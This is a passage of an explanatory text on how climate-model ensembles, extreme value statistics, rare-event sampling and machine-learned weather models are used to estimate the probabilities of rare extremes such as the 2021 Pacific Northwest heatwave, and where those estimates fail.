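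A common flaw limits how much confidence unanimity can justify. If the chance of such a flaw is 5%, the models will all answer "yes" at least 5% of the time even when no catastrophe is coming. Their agreement therefore can't be more than 20 times as likely with a catastrophe coming as without one. To make a 1% event more likely than not, that ratio has to exceed 99, so the chance of a common flaw would have to be below about 1%. If it is higher, adding more models that agree can't raise the event's probability above 50%.

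*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out the general theory behind such cases. In one example, witnesses at a police line-up pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. The line-up also has a 1% chance of being biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect is initially 50% likely to be guilty, confidence in guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues compare this with a rule in the Talmud under which a defendant went free if the court condemned him unanimously.

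They also give an example involving very small probabilities. A common computer test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so 64 independent repetitions should reduce the chance of error to 2⁻¹²⁸. But they estimate the chance that a memory fault will alter the program within a month so that it accepts every number at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the calculated risk, and repeating the test does not reduce it. Similarly, if someone calculates from an ensemble that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, the chance that the models are all wrong is likely to matter much more than the calculated figure.

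When an event is rare, models usually all predict that it won't happen. Suppose the numbers are as before, except that the common flaw makes every model predict "no", as a missing mechanism might. Five "no" predictions then reduce the probability of catastrophe from 1% to about 0.08%, compared with about one in 6 million if there were no possibility of a flaw. Twenty reduce it only to 0.3%, because twenty sound models would probably have produced a false alarm or two, so unanimity makes the flaw more likely.

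This last reversal depends on the false-alarm rate of 10%, which is high for a rare event. If sound models gave false alarms only 1% of the time, twenty "no" answers would be normal and would not suggest a flaw. The probability would then be between 0.05% and 0.06% with either five or twenty models, so the extra fifteen would reduce reassurance only slightly.

Gunn and colleagues point out that they also simplify by usually assuming that a flaw destroys all the information in the evidence. If a flawed test still provides a little information, confidence falls as agreement accumulates and then rises again. The 5% in the example above is invented too, because nobody has a record of rare catastrophes from which to estimate it.

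### Truth as one more draw from the ensemble

James Annan and Julia Hargreaves, who co-wrote the study by Yokohata and colleagues, think some of the worry about dependence comes from treating models as repeated measurements scattered around the truth. If models behaved this way, their errors would be uncorrelated on average, and the ensemble average would approach the observations as models were added. Knutti and colleagues found that neither was true of CMIP's third phase. Annan and Hargreaves therefore prefer the other assumption the IPCC guidance describes, that reality is like one more member of the ensemble.

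Models can have correlated errors even when they are drawn independently. Suppose the truth T and the models M₁, M₂ and so on are all independent draws from one pool with variance s². Each model's error, Mᵢ − T, has variance 2s². Any two errors contain the same T, so their covariance is s² and their correlation is 0.5. By the formula for the effective number, thirty such models are equivalent to fewer than two models with independent errors. This happens even though the models share no code and the pool isn't biased, because the truth, like any single draw, usually lies some way from the centre. Averaging more models won't locate the truth, but their spread is still a fair guide to where it might be. Correlated errors alone therefore don't show that an ensemble is defective.

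A rank histogram, a tool from weather forecasting, can partly test whether the truth behaves like another draw. At each point on a map, the researcher ranks the observed value among the models' values. With ten models, there are eleven possible ranks. If the observation is like another model, it should take each rank about equally often across the map, and a chart of the ranks will be flat. If the ensemble is too narrow, the observation will often fall at or beyond its edges, and the chart will be U-shaped. A dome-shaped chart means that the ensemble is too broad, and a sloped one means that it is biased in one direction.

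Yokohata and colleagues applied the test to two multi-model ensembles from CMIP's third phase and four perturbed-parameter ensembles. They used nine features of the present climate, including temperature, rainfall, air pressure and several measures of radiation, and where possible the temperature trend from 1960 to 1999. The first multi-model ensemble passed all ten tests. The second passed eight out of nine, and a single narrow failure among so many tests could easily be chance. The perturbed-parameter ensembles failed between two and eight tests each. The worst result came from an ensemble with 100 versions of one American model, so a large number of runs did not make up for a lack of variety. (Its designers might have done better by varying other parameters.)

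This is evidence for multi-model ensembles and against the claim that their spread is plainly too narrow. But the test is not very strict. A global map has thousands of points, but because neighbouring points tend to have similar errors, Yokohata and colleagues estimated that it contained only about ten independent values. Modellers had also tuned their models to observations, which tends to centre the ensemble on the observed value. An ensemble can also pass globally while its members share local errors. All six ensembles tended to overestimate how much sunlight clouds reflect over parts of the Pacific.

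Passing the test on present-day averages is even weaker evidence that an ensemble will be reliable for future extremes. Yokohata and colleagues state that passing it today does not guarantee reliable projections. A twenty-year average contains almost no information about a once-in-a-century heatwave, and a map of today's climate cannot show whether the models include a process that will start to matter only in a warmer world. Even if the truth is like another draw from the same distribution as the models, it has a 1-in-31 chance of lying above all thirty of them. The rank histogram puts every such case in the same end column, whether the truth is slightly above the highest model or far above it.

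### Weighting for performance and independence

Most studies weight every model equally. The alternative is to give more weight to models that match observations well and less to those that largely duplicate others.

Kuma and colleagues tried two ways of correcting for duplication. Family weighting divides a family's weight equally among its members. Ancestry weighting divides the weight at each branch of the family tree. If an original model has two descendants, each receives half its weight, and if one of those splits in two, the resulting models receive a quarter each. Both methods gave similar results. For CMIP's sixth phase, they lowered the average climate sensitivity by about 0.25°C, mainly because closely related models with high sensitivity counted for less. For the fifth phase, they made almost no difference.

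So the correction can matter, but its quality depends on how dependence is measured. According to Katzenberger and colleagues, there is still no generally accepted definition of model independence. Weighting by ancestry treats the varied descendants of the Community Climate Model as near-duplicates, and it can't detect when unrelated groups have made the same mistake. Weighting by similarity of output has the problem Pirtle and colleagues identified, because it penalises accurate models for agreeing with each other.

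Weighting models by performance assumes that past accuracy is a guide to future accuracy. Yokohata and colleagues cite some support for this in a study by Hall and Qu, which found a close relationship between present-day behaviour and future change across a multi-model ensemble. But they also cite a study in which the size of the seasonal cycle was strongly related to climate sensitivity across versions of a single model. That relationship had no power to predict the sensitivity of the models in CMIP's third phase.

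The two aims can also conflict, because rewarding performance may favour a cluster of similar, mainstream models, while rewarding independence favours unusual ones, some of which are unusual because they are bad. Katzenberger and colleagues warn that weighting schemes may penalise outliers that contain valuable information. The only model that simulates a rare catastrophe may be such an outlier. If one model out of thirty simulates a collapse, equal weighting gives the collapse a share of about 3%, and a scheme that cuts that model's weight to a tenth gives it about 0.3%. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the model differs, which can't be determined from its weight. If none of the thirty simulates a collapse, its share is zero under any set of weights.

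## Estimating the probability of an event that has hardly ever happened

An event that no run in an ensemble shows may still happen, but the missing runs set an upper limit on its probability. When an event has probability p, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

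The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Thirty runs without a collapse are compatible with a probability near 10%. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, a modeller needs about 3,000 runs without a collapse. The runs must also be independent. If thirty models provided only as much information about the collapse as three independent ones, the limit would be 63%.

Estimating a small probability takes even more runs than setting a limit on it. *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times* (Finkel and O'Gorman, 2025) gives the relative error of a probability estimated by simple counting as about 1/√(Np), where N is the number of simulated years and p is the yearly probability. A modeller therefore needs about 10,000 simulated years to estimate the probability of a once-a-century storm to within 10%, and about 100,000 for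 a once-a-millennium storm. Nearly all the computing time goes to simulating years without such a storm.

### Extrapolating from lesser extremes

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that uses moderately rare events to estimate the probability of rarer ones. The analyst divides a record into blocks, usually years, and keeps only the highest value from each, called the block maximum. Ronald Fisher, Leonard Tippett and Boris Gnedenko showed between 1928 and 1943 that the maxima of long blocks tend to follow one family of curves for a wide range of data, much as averages tend to follow the bell curve. This family is the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution:

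P(maximum ≤ y) = exp{−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ indicates where a typical year's maximum lies, the scale σ indicates how much the maxima vary from year to year, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is negative, the curve ends at a ceiling of μ − σ/ξ, and any higher value has zero probability; otherwise there is no ceiling. The return period of a value y is 1 divided by the probability that a year's maximum exceeds y.

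The shape matters enormously for rare events. Suppose a town's hottest day of the year has a location of 30°C and a scale of 1.7°C:

| Shape ξ | Ceiling | 10-year heat | 100-year heat | Return period of 36°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 34.3°C | 32.5°C | 33.6°C | Infinite (impossible) |
| −0.2 | 38.5°C | 33.1°C | 35.1°C | About 450 years |
| 0 | None | 33.8°C | 37.8°C | About 35 years |

The three curves differ by only 1.3°C for once-a-decade heat, so all of them may fit a few decades of measurements fairly well. But 36°C is impossible on one curve, while on another it is likely within a lifetime.

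The method also assumes that the rarest events come from the same process as the ordinary ones. This assumption is often reasonable for heat and rain, but not for a change of regime such as the collapse of an ocean current.

### The heatwave of June 2021

In late June 2021, extreme heat killed hundreds of people in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, studied an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. They averaged each day's maximum temperature over the area and took the hottest day of each year. The record before 2021 was 34.0°C, and the 2021 value was 39.7°C.

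The researchers used a GEV distribution whose location parameter rises with global temperature. They first fitted it to the data up to 2020, which it described very well. The shape parameter was about −0.4, and the fit implied a maximum possible temperature of about 35.5°C, give or take 1.3°C. The heatwave exceeded that maximum by about 4°C.

Philip and colleagues then tried two other fits. The first still used only the data up to 2020 but rejected every curve with a ceiling below 39.7°C, which changed the shape to about −0.2. It matched the earlier years noticeably worse and gave a return period of at least 10,000 years. The second included 2021 and gave a return period of about 1,000 years, with a 95% confidence interval that went down to 100 years. The researchers adopted the 1,000-year figure but considered none of the three fits fully satisfactory.

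Researchers study a heatwave because it is extreme, so including it in the data may make such heat look more common than it is. Leaving it out, however, discards their most informative measurement. Philip and colleagues chose their area partly by where people live, which reduces the bias from including the heatwave but doesn't remove it.

They also considered two explanations for the size of the jump: the region may have had extraordinarily bad luck, or feedbacks may have amplified the heat as they had not in earlier heatwaves. In the second case, no curve fitted to the earlier heatwaves will give the right probability. They assumed bad luck but left the question open. *Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) cites some evidence for the second explanation. In an earlier study of individual weather stations, adding the 2021 temperatures produced a statistically significant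 lack of fit to the GEV distribution at many stations, though very bad luck could also have that effect.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was analysing each station, or one regional average, on its own. A heatwave affects many stations at once, so records from the whole region can help estimate what could happen at any one of them. They fitted a single spatial model to 438 stations, using data from 1950 to 2020 and allowing for greenhouse gases, El Niño, drought and urban growth. More than 96% of the station temperatures in 2021 fell within the model's central estimates of the ceilings.

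This suggests that the heat had looked impossible partly because of the statistical method. But the researchers designed their model after the heatwave, knowing what it had to explain. An upper limit above 39.7°C also makes such heat possible but not necessarily likely. Spatial models also need an assumption about how much extremes at different places tend to occur together as they become rarer. In *On the Importance of Tail Assumptions in Climate Extreme Event Attribution*, Li and Castro-Camilo (2025) compared three such assumptions and found that a wrong one could substantially change estimates of human influence.

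Zhang and colleagues report that McKinnon and Simpson searched a large ensemble from one climate model for comparably extreme heat in places with a similar temperature distribution. They found events with a return period of about 100,000 years. Estimates of the heatwave's return period therefore differ by a factor of 100, even excluding the fit under which it was impossible.

### Simulating the missing years

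Weather centres made good forecasts of the 2021 heat several days ahead, so atmospheric models can produce temperatures far outside the local record. This makes it tempting to use simulated data where historical data are lacking.

Researchers can estimate the probability of a very rare event by reusing old forecasts. The UK Met Office's UNSEEN method ("unprecedented simulated extremes using ensembles") pools hindcasts, which are forecasts run for past dates from the conditions observed at the time. Each run soon drifts away from the weather that occurred and becomes an alternative version of the same season. According to the Met Office's *Predicting extreme weather*, this gave researchers about a hundred times as much simulated weather as observed weather, and they estimated a 7% risk of record monthly rainfall in south-east England. The Met Office's *High risk of unprecedented rainfall*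 (2017) puts the chance that at least one region will break its monthly record at 1 in 3 each winter. Researchers could not have obtained either estimate by counting past months that exceeded the existing record, because there were none.

Machine learning has made much larger ensembles practical. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) separately trained 29 neural networks to predict the weather, using a reconstruction of past conditions. They ran each network from 256 slightly different starting states, for a total of 7,424 forecasts. They repeated this for each of the 92 days of summer 2023, and each forecast covered 15 days. The ensemble for one start date took 45 minutes on 256 graphics processors.

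The ensemble has 7,424 runs because, if forecasts follow a bell curve, it takes about 7,000 to expect one that is four standard deviations from the average. By the 3/n rule, if the runs are independent and none of them produces an event, the event's probability is below about 1 in 2,500. That limit applies to the weather that could follow from one particular starting state, so it is not a return period for the climate as a whole.

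Rare-event sampling takes a different approach and makes each simulated year more useful. Suppose a certain heatwave occurs in one run out of 1,000. If one run in ten reaches a moderate temperature, one in ten of those reaches a higher one, and one in ten of those becomes the heatwave, then the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1. A modeller can estimate each factor from far fewer than 1,000 runs. Finkel and O'Gorman (2025), in *Rare event sampling for moving targets*, use an algorithm that works roughly as follows:

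1. Run a set of simulations from different starting states and record the most extreme value in each.
2. Set a threshold and discard the runs that stay below it.
3. Copy the remaining runs from a point before they crossed the threshold, disturb the copies slightly, and keep those that cross it too.
4. Reduce the statistical weight of the runs to compensate for this deliberate selection, then raise the threshold and repeat.

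The timing of the disturbance is critical because copies that split off too late repeat the original event almost exactly, while copies that split off too early lose the conditions that made it extreme. Timing is especially difficult for rainstorms and short bursts of heat, which may be over before the copies have had time to diverge.

With suitable timing, Finkel and O'Gorman's algorithm estimated long return periods five to ten times as efficiently as ordinary simulation. For example, it could estimate a 150-year event from 20 years of simulation. They tested it on a simplified planet with no land or seasons, where they could compare its results with thousands of years of ordinary simulation by the same model.

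All these methods reduce sampling error, the error that comes from having too few examples, but they don't remove the model's bias. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, but the model produces it in only 0.1% of runs. After 100,000 runs, the modeller will have seen about 100 events and will report a 95% interval of roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. The true value is far outside that interval, and more runs would only narrow it around the wrong number. A comparison with a longer simulation by the same model would not reveal the mistake.

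Mahesh and colleagues treat a realistic spread of forecasts as a precondition for running a huge ensemble. They first checked a 58-member version, which performed about as well as a leading physics-based system. That is good evidence for common outcomes, since past forecasts provide plenty of cases to check, but weaker evidence for runs four standard deviations from the mean. All 29 networks also learned from the same data, so they could share an error at such extremes.

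Irving, Stellema and Risbey (2026), in *Quantifying the uncertainty associated with extreme weather likelihood estimates*, applied the UNSEEN approach to extreme heat and rain across Australia, using hindcasts from several climate models. The extreme value fit contributed trivial uncertainty because there was so much simulated data. Differences between the models, which a study using a single model could not have detected, accounted for 60–70% of the total uncertainty, and the correction of their biases accounted for another 30–40%. At most locations, the total uncertainty was at least as large as that of an estimate from the short observational record.

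### Combining tail estimates in event attribution

Researchers regularly combine tail estimates from several models in extreme event attribution, which estimates how much climate change has altered the probability of an event. Their usual measure is the probability ratio, p₁/p₀, where p₁ is the yearly probability of an event at least as extreme as the one observed in today's climate, and p₀ is the same probability in a climate without human influence. A flood with a return period of 100 years now and 300 years before industrialisation has a ratio of 3.

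A model can get the ratio of an event's probabilities with and without human influence roughly right even if its temperatures are wrong, so analysts often match events by rarity instead of temperature. Jeon, Paciorek and Wehner (2016), in *Quantile-based Bias Correction and Uncertainty Quantification of Extreme Event Attribution Statements*, did this for the record heat of summer 2011 in the central United States. Summers varied too much in the model they used, so heat of that size was not particularly rare in it. They estimated the event's probability from observations, found the temperature that was equally rare in the model's present climate, and calculated how rare that temperature was in the model without human influence. They warn that such a correction could hide serious errors in how a model produces heatwaves.

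Philip and colleagues did something similar for the 2021 heatwave. They looked at the 1-in-1,000-year heat in each model, whatever its temperature, so a model that could not produce 39.7°C could still contribute to their result. Twenty-one models passed their tests of realism. All had a negative shape parameter, between about −0.18 and −0.29, which implies that the region's heat has a ceiling. The height of that ceiling varies among the models, from about 5 to 10°C above the location parameter (a typical year's peak), when calculated by dividing each model's scale parameter by the size of its shape parameter.

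To combine the results, Philip and colleagues followed the procedure of World Weather Attribution (WWA), an international group that analyses extreme events soon after they happen. It has three steps:

1. Average the estimates from the observational datasets, with a margin of error that reflects both the shortness of the records and the differences between datasets.
2. Take a weighted average of the model estimates. The weight of model j is 1/(σⱼ² + τ²), where σⱼ² is the variance due to its limited number of simulated years and τ² is the variance due to real differences between models.
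3. Combine the two averages, giving more weight to the one with the narrower interval.

The researchers concluded that climate change had made heat like that of the 2021 heatwave at least 150 times more likely and about 2°C hotter. The ratio is only a lower bound because, in some fits, the maximum possible temperature in the cooler climate was below the one observed, which makes p₀ zero and the ratio infinite. The researchers replaced infinite values with 10,000. They also reported a version of the last step that gives the observations and the models equal weight, because a bias common to all the models would not show up in their spread. If the observations are reliable, this weighting partly corrects for such a bias.

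Haufs, Bücher and Schröter (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution*, argue that the WWA procedure gives intervals that are much too wide. Averaging m equally uncertain, independent models should divide the error variance by m. The WWA formula leaves it undivided, so the interval does not narrow as more models agree. The final step then doubles the variance. Haufs and colleagues propose corrections for both problems, as well as a different method that combines the parameters of the fitted GEV distributions and calculates the probability ratio only at the end. This avoids most infinite values.

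The methods were tested on 1,000 sets of artificial data, each with two closely related observational datasets and ten climate models. The true probability ratio was about 2.6. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of cases.

| Method | Intervals containing the true ratio | Upper end of a typical interval divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|
| Original WWA | 100% | About 22 |
| Modified WWA | 92.0% | About 2.1 |
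| Combined parameters (better version) | 94.3% | About 2.3 |

The original method was never wrong, but an interval of, say, 0.5 to 11 is not very informative. In 39% of the tests, the observations also gave an infinite upper limit, so they had almost no weight in the final answer.

These tests support the criticism only if the models' errors are independent and their parameters are centred on the truth. Haufs and colleagues built in both assumptions, so the narrower intervals were bound to do well, but the errors of real climate models are correlated. By the formula behind the effective number of models, the WWA interval for the models is correct if the correlation is 1, and the modified interval is correct if it is 0. For ten models with a correlation of 0.3, the correct interval would be about 60% as wide as the WWA interval but nearly twice as wide as the modified one. Haufs and colleagues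 list shared biases and dependent models as subjects for future work.

The choice of method can change whether a real event is attributed to climate change. In September 2024, Storm Boris caused floods in Central Europe that killed at least 27 people. Haufs and colleagues analysed its four-day rainfall with two observational datasets and ten climate models. They found no statistically significant effect of climate change with the original WWA method, but with either the modified method or the combined parameters, they found that warming had made such rain more likely. The observations alone were inconclusive under every method. The significant result therefore depends on the climate models, and on treating them as independent.

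Even a perfect estimate of the correlation between models would not remove an error that all the data sources share. Haufs and colleagues acknowledge this for observational datasets, which may use the same rain gauges or similar methods of filling gaps. Suppose the true value is T, every dataset has the same error b, and datasets 1 and 2 also have errors e₁ and e₂ of their own. The difference between their estimates is

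(T + b + e₁) − (T + b + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

The shared error b cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another, so no analysis of the differences can detect it. The two rainfall datasets for Storm Boris give nearly identical values for the years they both cover, and would still agree if both missed a fifth of the heaviest rain.

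## Fidelity: whether the models can represent the extreme event

Extra runs and better statistics can determine how often a model produces an extreme event, but not whether the real system produces it as often. That depends on the model's fidelity, meaning how well it reproduces the processes that matter for the question. Experts can agree on the results of thirty models and still disagree about the models' fidelity.

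### Adequacy for purpose

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), Parker argued that scientists should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. No model reproduces everything, so it makes little sense to ask whether one is good in general. A metro map with badly distorted distances is adequate for choosing where to change trains but not for estimating the walking distance between stations. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg apply a similar standard to risk assessment, calling a model adequate if it can predict the relevant features at the required precision. They write that a climate model that gets only global temperature right may be adequate for some questions, but not for working out how emissions will affect people's well-being, which depends on local temperature and rainfall.

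To forecast a rare extreme, a model has to produce the event about as often as it really occurs, and keep doing so as conditions change. It can match the present frequency by accident. Steigman (2026), in *Climate Models Are Missing the First Warning Signs*, summarises a study by Klif and colleagues of how 11 climate models simulate eastern Mediterranean heatwaves. The models generally reproduced the heatwaves but often delayed, weakened or missed the build-up in the preceding days, and none captured an observed link with the South Asian monsoon. If the monsoon changes, these models may therefore get the future frequency of heatwaves wrong even where they get the present one right.

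### Why skill on averages says little about the tail

Overall accuracy scores barely register rare events. Suppose a model's typical temperature error is 2°C, except on the hottest day in every thousand, when it is 5°C. The root mean square error, a standard score, is then

√(0.999 × 2² + 0.001 × 5²) ≈ 2.005

A perfectly consistent model would score 2.000, so almost nobody would notice the difference.

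The physics can also change in the tail. On an ordinary warm day, evaporation from moist soil uses up some of the sun's energy. Once the soil has dried out, more of that energy heats the air, and a stationary high-pressure system can then push temperatures far beyond the usual range. A model that represents moist soil almost perfectly could still get these temperatures wrong.

*Global emergence of regional heatwave hotspots outpaces climate model simulations* (Kornhuber, Bartusek and colleagues, 2024) tested whether climate models capture recent changes in the hottest days. For each place and year from 1958 to 2022, the study took the 99th percentile of daily maximum temperature (roughly the fourth-hottest day) and subtracted the 87.5th percentile, which represents an ordinary hot day. If the difference grows over time, the hottest days are warming faster than ordinary hot ones. Without this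 subtraction, a model could fail merely by getting the region's general warming wrong. The study compared 49 model runs with ERA5, a reanalysis that combines past observations with a weather model to reconstruct the weather on a global grid.

The models reproduced moderate trends well, but the land area where the gap grew by more than 0.5°C per decade was about four times as large in the reanalysis as in the models. In southern South America, the Arabian Peninsula and the high Arctic, the observed trend was stronger than in any of the 49 runs. Using up to 109 runs, all with observed sea-surface temperatures, did not help much, and neither did finer grids.

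The regional results look somewhat worse for the models than they are, because Kornhuber and colleagues picked out regions where the observed trend was strong. Some of those trends are probably strong partly by chance, and a sound model would usually show weaker ones. The global comparison of land areas avoids this problem. The reanalyses also disagree, and an older one, JRA-55, has weaker trends in all the highlighted regions. In parts of Siberia and northern Africa, the hottest days have warmed more slowly than ordinary hot days, and the models underestimated that difference too. They seem to make strong changes in the tail too rare in both directions, and nobody could have found this failure by checking average warming.

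### Machine-learned weather models and unseen extremes

Machine-learned weather models are neural networks that contain no equations of motion and learn from decades of reanalysis how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Researchers can therefore remove an extreme event from the training data and test whether the model can still forecast it. They cannot run the same test on a conventional climate model, because the people who built it may already know about the event.

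In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained 25 copies of the weather model FourCastNet, five on each of five datasets. One dataset was complete. Another left out every moment with a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or stronger, which removed a quarter of the data. A third left out the same amount at random but kept the strong cyclones. The researchers then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms, the strongest kind.

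The models trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The models trained without them forecast storms that barely exceeded the strongest in their training data. When they started from a storm already stronger than that, they predicted it would weaken. The test ran five of these models, trained separately, from 51 starting states for each storm. Apart from a few runs that became numerically unstable, none of the 255 forecasts per storm came near the observed intensity. A forecaster who relied on their agreement would have dismissed the possibility of a catastrophic storm that did occur.

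All these models had similar accuracy on everyday weather, so their usual scores gave no warning. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) reports a related result for an ocean emulator, a network that imitates a conventional ocean model. As training went on, better scores on common measures did not guarantee better results for the climate of 6,000 years ago.

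Sun and colleagues' last two datasets each lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. Models trained on these did much better in the missing basin than models trained without strong cyclones from any basin, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics, which were in all the training data, did not help in the same way, probably because different processes drive them. So a model may still be able to represent an event without local precedent if something with the same dynamics has happened elsewhere.

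Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested models on every case in 2020 when the temperature or wind at a point on the map broke that point's 1979–2017 record for the month. (This is a different group from the one that reanalysed the 2021 heatwave.) The cases included 162,751 heat records, many of them from neighbouring points in the same heatwave. Most of the machine-learned models beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on temperature overall, but the physics-based forecast beat all of them on records at nearly every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if each forecast had a soft ceiling near the old record. These models also tended to fail on the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data.

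*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison was unfair. The learned models in the comparison each give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, so their best possible forecast is the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. If there is a 30% chance of 40°C and a 70% chance of 32°C, the best such forecast is 34.4°C, even if the model has the odds exactly right. The physics-based forecast is one simulated future, so it can reach 40°C.

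They therefore compared two newer machine-learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. For heat records three days ahead, the learned systems scored 21% and 24% better than the physics-based ensemble on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecast probabilities and what happened. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble forecast, whereas the learned systems were close to calibrated. A standard statistical correction improved the physics-based forecasts but overcorrected for records, which then occurred only 0.72 times as often as forecast.

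This is good evidence that machine-learned ensembles can handle ordinary heat records, but it covers one variable in one year, and the choice of reference data affects the result. ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. The learned systems no longer performed consistently better when ERA5 was the reference. They did perform better when the reference was measurements from 5,778 weather stations, although about half of those records were hotter than every run in their ensembles.

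Wessel and colleagues also accept that their results don't rule out a limit on extrapolation. Forecasting a temperature that breaks a local monthly record by a degree requires much less extrapolation than forecasting a storm stronger than any in the training data, so their findings are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues.

Performance also varies between features of the same event. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that one learned ensemble predicted the positions of tropical cyclones better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. But its peak winds were too weak, and ECMWF's were closer to the observed winds. The learned ensemble might therefore be adequate for deciding which stretch of coast to warn but not how strong the shelters must be. Track skill also varies between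 storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the learned model Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models overall but did worse on the rare storms that turn abruptly.

One remedy is to train networks on simulated extremes that have never occurred. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) describes an emulator that closely matches the rainfall and wind of the detailed physics-based model it imitates, out to the 99.9999th percentile. It can therefore generate very rare events with little computing, but it will copy any error in the tail of the physics-based model.

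### When other evidence overrules the ensemble

For the IPCC's sixth assessment, in 2021, other evidence about climate sensitivity conflicted with part of the ensemble. Using several lines of evidence, the IPCC judged it very likely (at least 90%) that the true value lies between 2 and 5°C, which leaves at most a 10% chance that it is below or above that range. *#NotAllModels*, a commentary by the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2021), counts 50 models in the latest phase of CMIP, eight of which had a sensitivity above 5°C. Treating the share of models as a probability would give a 16% chance that the true value is that high.

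Most of the eight models came from highly respected groups and reproduced present-day climate very well. But the eight conflicted with evidence of how much the planet has warmed in response to greenhouse gases, both recently and in the distant past. When projecting future temperatures, the IPCC therefore screened the models against observed warming and gave less weight to those with sensitivities outside its range.

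It still used them, though, to map what the world would look like at 1.5, 2 or 4°C of warming. A model that reaches 4°C decades too early may still be informative about where the rain falls at 4°C. This is an example of judging a model by its adequacy for purpose, meaning whether it is good enough for the particular question being asked.

In the previous phase of CMIP, the models' sensitivities happened to lie close to the range that experts considered reasonable on other grounds. Counting models was no better justified then, as Schmidt points out, but it made little practical difference. The case also shows that overruling an outlier responsibly requires independent evidence about the quantity in dispute, which climate scientists had. Someone who down-weights the only model that simulates the collapse of an ocean current usually has no such evidence.

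### Can a tiny structural error ruin a probability?

Some philosophers think that even a nearly perfect model could give useless probabilities. Forecasters deal with the butterfly effect, the growth of tiny errors in the starting state, by running an ensemble and giving probabilities. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith argued that in nonlinear systems a tiny error in the equations can ruin those probabilities, a problem known as the hawkmoth effect.

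Their example is a pond of fish. Let x be the population as a fraction of the maximum possible. A modeller thinks that each generation follows from the last by

x → 4x(1 − x)

but the true rule is a mixture, 90% of the modeller's formula and 10% of a slightly different one:

x → 0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.1 × (16/5)x(1 − 2x² + x³)

Starting from the same population, the two rules never differ by more than 0.005 after one generation. If both start at 0.2, they give the following values:

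| Generation | Modeller's rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

An ensemble does not solve the problem. Suppose the modeller knows only that the population starts between 0.1999 and 0.2001 and runs the model from a thousand values in that range. After eight generations, every run gives a population between about 0.37 and 0.43, so the modeller assigns zero probability to a population above 0.9. Under the true rule, every one of those values leads to a population between about 0.91 and 0.95, so a population above 0.9 was certain.

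Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg replied in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019). They accept that model error sometimes destroys a forecast's skill faster than ordinary chaos does, but they dispute that this is known to be common or that arbitrarily small errors can have this effect. They found the attempts to establish the stronger claim unconvincing.

The fish pond example gives some support to both sides. Small differences roughly double each generation, on average, so making the structural error a hundred times smaller keeps the forecast useful for another six or seven generations. A good enough model can therefore forecast any fixed period. The two rules also have nearly the same long-run statistics, with the population above 0.9 in about 20% of generations under either. The modeller's rule is therefore quite good for estimating how often large populations occur, even though it can't usefully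 predict the eighth generation.

Many questions about climate extremes are of the second kind. A return period is a long-run frequency, and a model can estimate it without predicting when a particular heatwave will happen. But small errors in the model's structure can distort that estimate. A slightly misplaced threshold, for instance, can make a model miss a change of regime. The hawkmoth argument is therefore a reason to test how sensitive a given probability is to the model's equations, but it doesn't prove that all such probabilities are worthless.

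### What doubt about fidelity does to a small probability

Where experts cannot settle whether the models are adequate, a forecaster can include the doubt in the calculation. Ord and colleagues start from the fact that a risk assessment gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound, which here means that the models are adequate for this event. Then

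P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the models give the catastrophe a probability of 0.01%, there is a 2% chance that they are structurally wrong in a way that matters, and the catastrophe would then have a probability of 5%. The total is

0.0001 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.11%. This is eleven times the models' figure, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong. Refining the 0.01% would be almost pointless. Even if it fell to zero, the total would still be 0.10%.
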